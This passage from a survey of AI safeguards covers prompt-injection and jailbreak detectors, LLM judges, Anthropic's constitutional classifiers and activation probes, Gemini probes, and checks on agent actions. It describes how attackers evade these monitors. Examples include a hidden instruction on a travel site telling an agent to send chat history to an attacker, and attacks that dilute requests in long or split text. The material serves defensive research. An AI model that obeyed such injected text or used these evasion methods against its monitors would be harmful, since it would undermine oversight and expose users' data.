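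*Defusing Explosive Prompts* found that with a fixed threshold of 0.5, its detector caught almost every attack in documents of any length, but the false positive rate rose with the number of windows. The detector still ranked documents well, with an AUC of 0.9978 at 2,000 words, so the problem was using one threshold for all document lengths. *BrowseSafe++* avoided part of this problem by choosing thresholds based on the scores of whole pages. At false positive rates of about 1%, its detector's F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) was 98.19% on HTML pages and 90.58% on the same pages in Markdown, a simplified text format. The gap may be because HTML retains the code that hides an injection from readers. A threshold chosen this way works only if the test pages are about as long as those the agent will read.

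Larger windows cause fewer false alarms but more misses, probably because a short injection affects the score less when more innocent text surrounds it. *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests detectors on long documents, found this pattern in most detectors. No window size gave any of them a good balance between false alarms and misses.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a general language model that receives a written policy and a text and decides whether the text violates the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is one current option, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as Prompt Guard 2. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses it to stop people from giving confidential information to coding agents. PolicyGuard sends the policy file as the system prompt and the user's text as the message. The judge returns its decision and the categories that apply in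 a fixed format that software can read.

For the shop, the operator might write a policy that prohibits messages claiming management's authority to change a refund rule but allows customers to ask for an exception. The software sends the judge this policy and the email with the false notice. The judge first generates reasoning that compares the notice with the two clauses, then answers with a decision to block and a category such as "false authority". A polite request for an exception would pass under the second clause. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes how gpt-oss-safeguard-20b puts the reasoning and the final answer in separate channels, so the operator's software can read the answer and log the reasoning for a reviewer.

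Operators can change the policy by editing a file. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a judge whose default policy covers more than 80 types of risk. Operators can narrow, extend or replace that policy while the system is running. Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for sorting prompts and responses into categories of harm, also accepts new categories in its prompt, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. But a judge that returns only a decision has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who wants it to be stricter has to rewrite the policy. The software also needs a rule for handling answers from the judge that it cannot read. In part of its tests, *CourtGuard* allowed up to 20 retries after a malformed answer.

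Written reasoning makes a judge slow because the model generates it one token at a time. *LPG* (2026) found that judges that write out their reasoning were more than ten times slower than its alternatives. Researchers are trying to keep the benefit of the reasoning without the delay. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces the written text with a few steps of internal computation, which reduces the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) first selects the relevant part of a large policy and then classifies the text against it. In its tests on agents, a separate check that approves actions took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a fine-tuned LLM judge.

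#### Why hostile text can manipulate a judge

Like the agent it protects, a judge can be manipulated by the text it reads. For example, a suspicious email may include a sentence addressed to the judge, claiming that someone has already approved the message. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge this risk for LlamaFirewall's LLM judge, which checks an agent's actions. Like Anthropic, they withhold tool outputs from the judge. They also use Prompt Guard to scan the text it does read.

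The judge has to read the hostile text to assess it. The operator can mark where the email begins and ends, tell the judge to treat everything in between as evidence, and accept only answers in the expected format. These measures make manipulation harder but do not rule it out. A small classifier is less exposed to such manipulation because it does not follow instructions and can only produce two scores. An attacker can still look for wording that lowers the malicious score, and Meta lists such adaptive attacks among Prompt Guard 2's limitations.

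### GuardrailAgent

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) combines stored attacks with a language model, which was GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests. Its three collections contain about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of the methods in 30 research papers, and about 900 responses that models gave after jailbreaks.

When a prompt arrives, the system finds the three most similar stored prompts and calculates a score from them. If the match is close, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the system compares the prompt with the summaries. These describe methods instead of wordings, so the system can recognize a known trick in new words. A prompt that passes both checks goes to the protected model. Unless that model refuses, the system compares its response with the stored responses before releasing it.

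The input check detected 93.1% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older model chosen for its weak safeguards, and both checks together detected 93.9%. Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0% when it checked prompts and responses, and Prompt Guard, which checks only prompts, detected 53.5%. The Prompt Guard tested was the first version, from 2024, so the comparison does not apply to Prompt Guard 2.

The researchers also had ChatGPT-5 write 1,000 harmless prompts. Most were everyday requests, such as help with an email to a professor, and 100 involved role-play. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of the 1,000 prompts, Prompt Guard flagged 0.6%, Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%, and OpenAI Moderation, an online filter for harmful content, flagged 2.2%. Real users write more unusual prompts, so all four rates could be higher in practice.

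If the stored attacks include a harmless request, similarity search can falsely flag other harmless requests on the same subject. For example, a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome matched a stored "jailbreak" that, in the parts Chang and colleagues quote, is a request for a travel itinerary. The software had gathered its examples automatically from popular datasets, and some of them may never have been attacks.

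To test the output check, Chang and colleagues used only jailbreaks that had made ChatGLM3-6B produce harmful content. The input check missed 13.7% of them, and the output check caught 15.9% of those misses. Out of 1,000 such jailbreaks, the system would stop 863 at the input and another 22 at the output, and 115 would get through. The output check raised the share of jailbreaks caught by only about two percentage points, though Chang and colleagues describe it as effective secondary protection.

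The low figure also limits how the system learns from its mistakes. When the output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for its collection of known jailbreaks, but it cannot learn this way from attacks that both checks miss. When the collections started empty, this feedback raised the detection rate at the input from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. It worked best on attacks built from fixed templates and much less well on those that another language model had rewritten repeatedly.

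Checking a prompt took an average of 6.8 seconds, and checking a response took another 3.6 seconds. This cost about $0.006 for a prompt stopped at the input and $0.009 for one that went through both checks. An agent that read 50 tool outputs in a task and scanned them one after another would spend more than five minutes waiting for the input check.

### Disturbing the prompt

Perturbation-based detectors use the refusals that developers have already trained into a model. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* that attackers usually need many rounds of refinement to turn a refused request into a successful jailbreak. They infer that a successful jailbreak is fragile, so a small change should bring the refusal back, while a harmless request should still get an answer after the same change.

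Their detector adds noise to the embedding of a token, usually the last one in the prompt, then runs the model and checks whether it refuses. If it doesn't, the detector tries a different change, until it gets a refusal or reaches a fixed number of attempts. If the model refuses, the detector labels the prompt a jailbreak and rejects it. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt. Weak noise has no effect and strong noise produces gibberish, so the detector has to search for a suitable change. Lin and colleagues found that most successful changes moved the embedding towards one of a few particular tokens, so the detector tries those directions first and then random amounts of noise.

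On three open models, the detector caught 87% to 100% of the jailbreaks from PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt to defeat another. It caught 52% to 68% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger method. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless prompts.

Other defences did worse against PAIR. On the model Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded 69% of the time without a defence and never with the new detector. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, left the rate at 69% because PAIR's prompts are fluent. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the prompt, reduced the rate to 55%. It also cut Vicuna's score on a test of following harmless instructions from 47.0% to 24.0%, while the new detector left the score unchanged.

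Lin and colleagues report that the search took 18 attempts on average to reach its final detection rate on Qwen2.5, one of the three open models. Harmless prompts should take the most computation, because the detector stops early only when it gets a refusal. With a limit of 50 attempts, an ordinary customer's question could trigger 50 extra runs of the model. The method also needs access to the model's embeddings, so for closed models the researchers ran the search on an open model and transferred the changes as substituted words. This detected 71% of PAIR's jailbreaks against GPT-4.1 and 83% against Gemini 2.5.

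For agents, the larger limitation is that the detector works only if the model is inclined to refuse the underlying request. A model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, but it has no reason to refuse to forward an email or issue a refund, since these are normal parts of an agent's work. A planted instruction to do either may therefore never produce the refusal that the detector looks for.

### The five approaches compared

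The delays in the table come from different hardware and different kinds of text, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| Approach | Cost per text | Delay | How an operator adapts it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Almost nothing | Under 0.1 ms for the patterns of Ahmed and colleagues | Edit the list | Misses new wording and flags harmless text that contains a listed phrase |
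| Similarity to stored attacks | One run of a small embedding model | Tens of milliseconds (37.6 ms for Reflex-Guard, which adds a classifier) | Add examples to the store | Flags harmless text on the same subject as a stored attack |
| Small classifier | One run of a small model for each window | 19.3 or 92.4 ms per window for Prompt Guard 2 | Train further on labelled examples | Misses manipulation without an open override and flags unfamiliar harmless text |
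| LLM judge | One run of a large model, or a fee | 255 ms for the older Llama Guard 2, and up to several seconds with written reasoning | Edit the written policy | The text being judged can mislead it |
| Disturbing the prompt | Up to dozens of runs of the protected model | Grows with the number of attempts | Change the number of attempts | Misses attacks that request something the model would not refuse |

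## How are prompts and responses checked together at an affordable cost?

Some manipulation is visible only in the model's response, so developers check responses as well as prompts. GuardrailAgent's response check took several seconds and ignored the prompt. A company that serves a large public chatbot needs a faster and more accurate check. Anthropic has published two generations of such a check, with their costs and test results, and Google DeepMind has published a related system for its Gemini models.

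### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, which are based on a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and forbids helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The allowed categories keep the classifiers from blocking every question that mentions a chemical.

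To turn this list into training data, a language model without safety training writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supply harmless questions, so the training uses no real customers' conversations. When a new kind of misuse appears, the developers edit the list, generate new examples and train again.

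The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the model answers. The output classifier reads the response as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the finished response will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the response. Users can therefore start reading without waiting for a check on the complete text.

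Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting people to break it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all forbidden questions in a field. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

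Sharma and colleagues then built a deployable version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of allowed content and smaller classifiers. In tests on software-generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this rise was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

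Anthropic also opened a demo to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least one of its eight questions had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, participants had an automated grader that told them when an answer was good enough. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

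### Judging a response together with its prompt

When separate classifiers check the prompt and the response, each can approve its half of a conversation that is harmful as a whole. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent whether another buyer lives at a certain address, and the agent replies, "Yes, that's right." A classifier that reads only the reply would have no basis for flagging it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers can exploit this gap in two ways. They can spread a request over harmless-looking text so that the input classifier misses it, and they can get the model to answer in terms that make sense only to someone who has read the prompt.

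Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, but scored 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this general kind. Because the drop varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that weaken the model less.

Anthropic's exchange classifier judges a response together with the prompt that produced it. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the response in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time with the conversation so far as context. It reuses stored computations, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch. Anthropic needed no new training method because its existing input classifier worked well when it continued reading into the response.

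Anthropic's exchange classifier replaced its separate input and output classifiers, but used about 50% more compute than the two combined. The old output classifier was a smaller model, while the exchange classifier was the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 and had to read every response as well as every prompt.

#### How Anthropic measured the difference

The red-team participants, people paid to attack the system, again looked for universal jailbreaks, this time with eight forbidden questions. The maximum bounty was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. For each question, a language model listed the key information in an unguarded model's answers. Other model calls then graded the responses against this list. A response counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk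 vulnerability.

Participants attacked some systems much more than others, so Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries. They exclude queries from users whom the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since they may have been using the free access for something other than attacking the systems.

Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older pair of classifiers in 695,000 queries (0.01871 per thousand) and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries (0.00885 per thousand). Four of the 13 attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions, and participants reported that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

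The rate fell by about half, but that comparison is based on only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally easy to break, and the vulnerabilities were distributed at random in proportion to the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

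### A cheap check before the costly one

Most conversations are plainly harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. A cascade checks everything with a detector that uses little compute and sends only what it flags to one that uses more. Many false alarms from the first detector are acceptable because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost per item as

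cost = c1 + p · c2

Here c1 is the cost of the first stage, c2 is the cost of the second, and p is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. The calculation of p includes only harmless traffic, on the assumption that attacks are a negligible share of the total.

Anthropic's first cascade used two exchange classifiers. The first stage cost about a third as much as the second, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the first stage costs 1 unit and the second costs 3, then

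cost = 1 + 0.10 · 3 = 1.3

The first stage accounts for 1 of these 1.3 units, or 77%, which matches the share Anthropic reports. Running the second stage on everything would take 3 units.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Without the cascade, Anthropic's newer second-stage classifier and the more efficient software around it used a third of the compute, so the cascade contributed a further factor of about 1.8.

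It had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.00878 per thousand, almost the same rate as the single exchange classifier. Participants found them in 33 hours on average, faster than for the single classifier. For this campaign, Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and shown participants sample questions with their grading criteria, so the two results are not strictly comparable. No attack in the bounty programme worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

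A cascade can miss attacks that its second stage would have caught, because the second stage checks only what the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch about 90%, fewer than either would alone. Anthropic reduced this loss by setting the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own red-team data.

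Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. The two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage cleared some harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged. They measured this advantage on a fixed set of examples and caution that it could disappear if attackers focus on deceiving the weaker first stage.

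### Activation probes

In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap stage took up most of the budget. The company's next step was to replace it with a detector that reuses work the guarded model has already done. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, turns them into a probability with a weighted sum, as one version of Reflex-Guard does with embeddings:

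p = sigmoid(W · activation + b)

W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a token has only three activations, 0.5, −1 and 2, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 1.2, and b is −1. The sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, and its sigmoid is 0.80.

A real probe uses far more numbers but still needs little arithmetic. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

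#### Why one high score should not trigger a flag

A linear probe scores every token separately, and an innocent word can produce a high score by accident. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the raw scores, the values before the sigmoid, over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

If a window of four tokens has scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3, the third token alone would give a probability of 0.99, but the average of −1 gives 0.27. Four harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 5, would still average 5. Anthropic got its best results with a window of about 16 tokens, and both shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through.

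When the probe is in use, the software replaces the window with an exponential moving average. It blends each new score into a running average in which older scores gradually count for less, so it stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

#### Learning from labels for whole conversations

The training data has one label for each exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. An honest customer and a fraudster may both begin with "I have a question about my order." If training treated every token equally, the probe would learn to score this harmless sentence near 0.5, because it appears both in conversations labeled harmful and in conversations labeled harmless.

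Anthropic's answer is a weighted softmax loss, a training penalty that counts most where the probe's score is highest:

loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t))

w_t = e^(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s / τ)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. It grows as the probe gives a lower probability to the correct label y. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and Anthropic set it to 1.

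Suppose an exchange has three averaged scores, −2, 0 and 3, with weights of 0.006, 0.047 and 0.946. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.09, because the high last score is correct and the low early scores have little weight. If it is harmless, the loss is 2.92, because the high last score is a false alarm and has almost all the weight. This matches how the software uses the probe, since one flag is enough to stop a response.

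#### How well the probe did alone

Anthropic trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-team campaigns. Anthropic set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. With activations from all layers, the probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. The probe did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as its second-stage one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. It did worse without the averaging, without the weighted loss, or with fewer layers.

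Researchers disagree about how well probes would withstand direct attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that internal states are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that a probe might be easier to defeat under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model the attacker is targeting. The 7,000 exchanges can't resolve this disagreement because the participants who wrote them were attacking other detectors.

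### The final Anthropic system

The system that Anthropic went on to test for production uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and when the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The final decision uses both raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, so the classifier's evidence that the exchange is harmless outweighs the probe's evidence that it is not. Averaging helps because the two detectors make different mistakes. On red-team exchanges, the probe and the separate classifier agreed less in how they ranked the attempts than two separate classifiers did. When Anthropic compared such combinations, it chose the weights on the same data it used to report the results, which slightly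 inflates them, although equal weights did nearly as well.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic. In the earlier units, where the second stage costs 3 and the probe costs almost nothing,

cost = 0 + 0.055 · 3 = 0.165

This is about an eighth of the first cascade's 1.3 units, and Anthropic reports the same reduction. The cost formula also shows the source of the saving. In the table, the second stage uses 100 units per item.

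| First stage | c1 | Share escalated, p | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, second stage reads everything | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Small language model | 33.3 | 10% | 43.3 |
| Small language model | 33.3 | 5.5% | 38.8 |
| Probe | about 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Probe | about 0 | 5.5% | 5.5 |

Lowering the escalated share, p, from 10% to 5.5% saves little if the first stage is a language model. If the first stage is a probe, the cost is nearly proportional to p, so an operator can calculate the cost of a lower, safer first threshold. For example, doubling p would double the cost, from 5.5 to 11.

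Red-team participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The next table compares the final system with the three earlier ones, with compute scaled so that the older pair's is 100.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative compute | Refusals in production |
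|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older pair of classifiers. If that pair added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the final system adds about 0.8%. Anthropic puts the figure at roughly 1%.

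Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured their own version of the older design in production and found that it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The number of wrong refusals an operator would see at a 0.05% refusal rate depends on its traffic and on how rare attacks are.

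The evidence that the redesign improved robustness is strongest when the three later systems are counted together. They had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older system, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A single vulnerability is too little evidence to show that the last system is better than the two before it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automated attack that has since broken Constitutional Classifiers, and recommends that developers monitor flags across many queries as well as checking each query.

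### Short attacks in long texts

A probe that scores each token must combine the scores into one verdict. If it takes the mean, which is the obvious choice, it can miss a short attack in a long text. Suppose the probe flags any text with a mean above 0, an attack occupies 20 tokens that score 6 each, and every harmless token scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the mean is (120 − 80) / 100 = 0.4, and the probe flags the text. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the mean is (120 − 9,980) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99, and the probe misses the same attack.

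Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because they often resemble questions from defenders checking code for weaknesses. The training prompts were short, so the researchers tested long ones by combining prompts with whole code repositories, which produced harmless texts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged across tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

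An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 87.88% of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts as well cut the miss rate to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

Their own design, MultiMax, takes the highest token score instead of an average:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

A small network first transforms the activations of token j into y_j. Each "head" h has its own weights v_h and can respond to a different sign of an attack. The probe takes each head's highest token score and adds these scores up. In the example above, a single head gives a score of 6 whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000, because adding harmless tokens cannot lower the maximum.

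But a maximum can rise as the text gets longer, because each additional harmless token is another chance of an accidental high score, as with the windows of a text classifier. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack but also flagged 43.97% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise for further tests, which computes a weighted average over every stretch of 10 tokens and takes the highest. One stray token that scores 6 among nine that score −1 gives a plain average of −0.3, while a stretch within the 20-token attack still gives 6.

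| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Attention probe, MultiMax at use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 3.94% |
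| Highest 10-token average (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as LLM judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate validation prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Those prompts were all short, so the thresholds did not control false alarms on long prompts. That helps explain why the MultiMax figure is so high.

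Google searched for better probe designs automatically using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs, and the two that Kramár and colleagues examined both used something like MultiMax. The later one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts.

### Two thresholds instead of one

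Anthropic's cascade escalates everything above one threshold. The Gemini cascade has two thresholds and uses the language model only for the cases in between:

- at or below the lower threshold, the probe treats the prompt as harmless;
- between the thresholds, an LLM judge decides;
- at or above the upper threshold, the probe flags the prompt itself.

With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a prompt that scores −4 passes, one that scores 5 is flagged, and one that scores 0.5 goes to the judge. The compute required is again c1 + p · c2, where p is now the share of prompts between the thresholds. The upper threshold saves compute on obvious attacks, but no second detector can correct a false alarm when the probe's score is above it.

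To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the judge deciding every case. They then switch cases to the probe from the top or bottom of the score range, each time picking the end that adds the least error per judge call saved. This gives the lowest error that a pair of thresholds can reach for each number of judge calls.

The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as an LLM judge and had a similar overall error. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone. At another setting, the cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything and had a lower weighted error. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than Flash as the second stage at any level of spending. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so these results support using a cascade more strongly than any particular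 pair of thresholds.

### What carries over to agents

All these systems look for dangerous content or requests for it. Anthropic trained its classifiers using a list about weapons, and Google trained its probes on questions about cyberattacks. A planted instruction to refund $90 to a stranger involves neither weapons nor cyberattacks. An operator could write a constitution for refunds and generate training data from it, but none of these results shows how well that would work. Sharma and colleagues note that they tested a chatbot with preset questions, which leaves open how well their classifiers would work in other uses.

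The exchange classifier's basic idea of checking prompts and responses together suits agents, since a detector often needs the user's request to judge a tool call. Anthropic already uses a two-stage check on its coding agent's actions.

Length is a larger problem for agents than for chatbots because every tool output adds text. Anthropic truncated the exchanges in its probe comparison to at most 20,000 tokens. The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues covers much longer texts but examined only the model's inputs. It did not test whether a probe can raise a flag partway through a response, which an operator would need to stop a bad tool call.

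They also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, and the selected probe missed 42.46% of these, twice as many as Flash did. The MultiMax version that missed only 3.94% flagged too many harmless long prompts to be practical.

Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products to detect injections, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). The paper also identifies a flaw in how researchers usually train such probes. They take the harmless examples from other moments of the same attacked runs, so a tool output's position or length can reveal whether it contains an injection. Probes trained this way flagged most harmless cases that resembled the attacks more closely than those examples did.

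A probe needs access to the model's activations and works only on the model it was trained on. An operator who hosts an open model can therefore train one, but an operator who uses a closed model through an online service has to rely on the developer's probes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, and Google has deployed probes in Gemini.

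The operator then also gets the developer's false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model. A laboratory's agent that summarises biology papers could have triggered such a classifier with no attacker involved.

Developers who want to watch for many kinds of misuse need many probes. At 377,000 operations per token each, 1,000 all-layer probes would need only about a twentieth of the compute of a classifier with 4 billion parameters. But *GateWatch* (2026) argues that the size of the weights becomes a burden when many monitors run together, and that engineers find it hard to explain why a probe with thousands of weights raised a flag. It introduces a more compact kind of probe and tests whether running 1,000 of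 them at once slows the model down.

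## How are an agent's actions checked before they run?

A detector can check a tool call before it runs by comparing what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. Suppose a customer writes to a shop's agent about her broken lamp, and a few steps later the agent requests a tool call that emails the customer list to an outside address. Nothing in her message calls for that email, so the detector can block it without reading the text that caused it. It makes no difference whether that text was a crude command or a well-forged courier's report. A detector that reads text, by contrast, has to recognise the attack, and an attacker can always reword it.

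The comparison works best when the request is specific. "Refund the lamp from order 1182" leaves little room for interpretation, but "sort out my last order" could justify a refund, a replacement or a cancellation. The comparison does not catch a biased recommendation, because the agent still takes the steps the user asked for. When the manipulator is the user, as with the undeserved $900 refund, the action matches the request, so the shop also has to check actions against its own policy.

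### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck, the LLM judge in Meta's LlamaFirewall, follows the agent's steps and looks for the point where they stop serving the user's goal. Its prompt contains a few worked examples. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe AlignmentCheck as experimental.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to plan a five-day beach trip for under $2,000. A travel review site the agent visits contains hidden instructions to send a summary of the user's chat history to an attacker. Prompt Guard 2 scans the page first. If it misses the injection, the agent may begin to summarise the chat, and AlignmentCheck should flag that step because it has nothing to do with planning a trip. The software then halts the agent before it contacts the attacker's server.

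Meta tested AlignmentCheck on its own benchmark of 600 scenarios set in simulated smartphone apps. Half the scenarios had injections planted in tool outputs. With Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught more than 80% of the hijacked runs and flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless ones. Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran it on the AgentDojo recordings they had used for Prompt Guard 2.

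| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck let through 16% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the text classifier, Prompt Guard 2, let through 43%. However, AlignmentCheck also flagged nearly one in ten of the harmless tasks that the agents had completed. The test used recordings, so each flag counted as a failed task, though a live agent might have found another way to finish. Together, the two detectors let through 10% of the attacks, rather than the 7% expected if their errors were independent, because they tended to miss the same ones.

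AlignmentCheck is much slower than Prompt Guard 2 because its judge reasons, and Meta is looking for ways to run AlignmentCheck on smaller models. The judge reads the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a hijacking before the agent acts on it. But this also exposes the judge to the agent's persuasive explanations, which Anthropic withholds from its action detector.

### Approval fatigue

Traditionally, a person checks a coding agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval,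 which suggests that they read the plans but click through the permission prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

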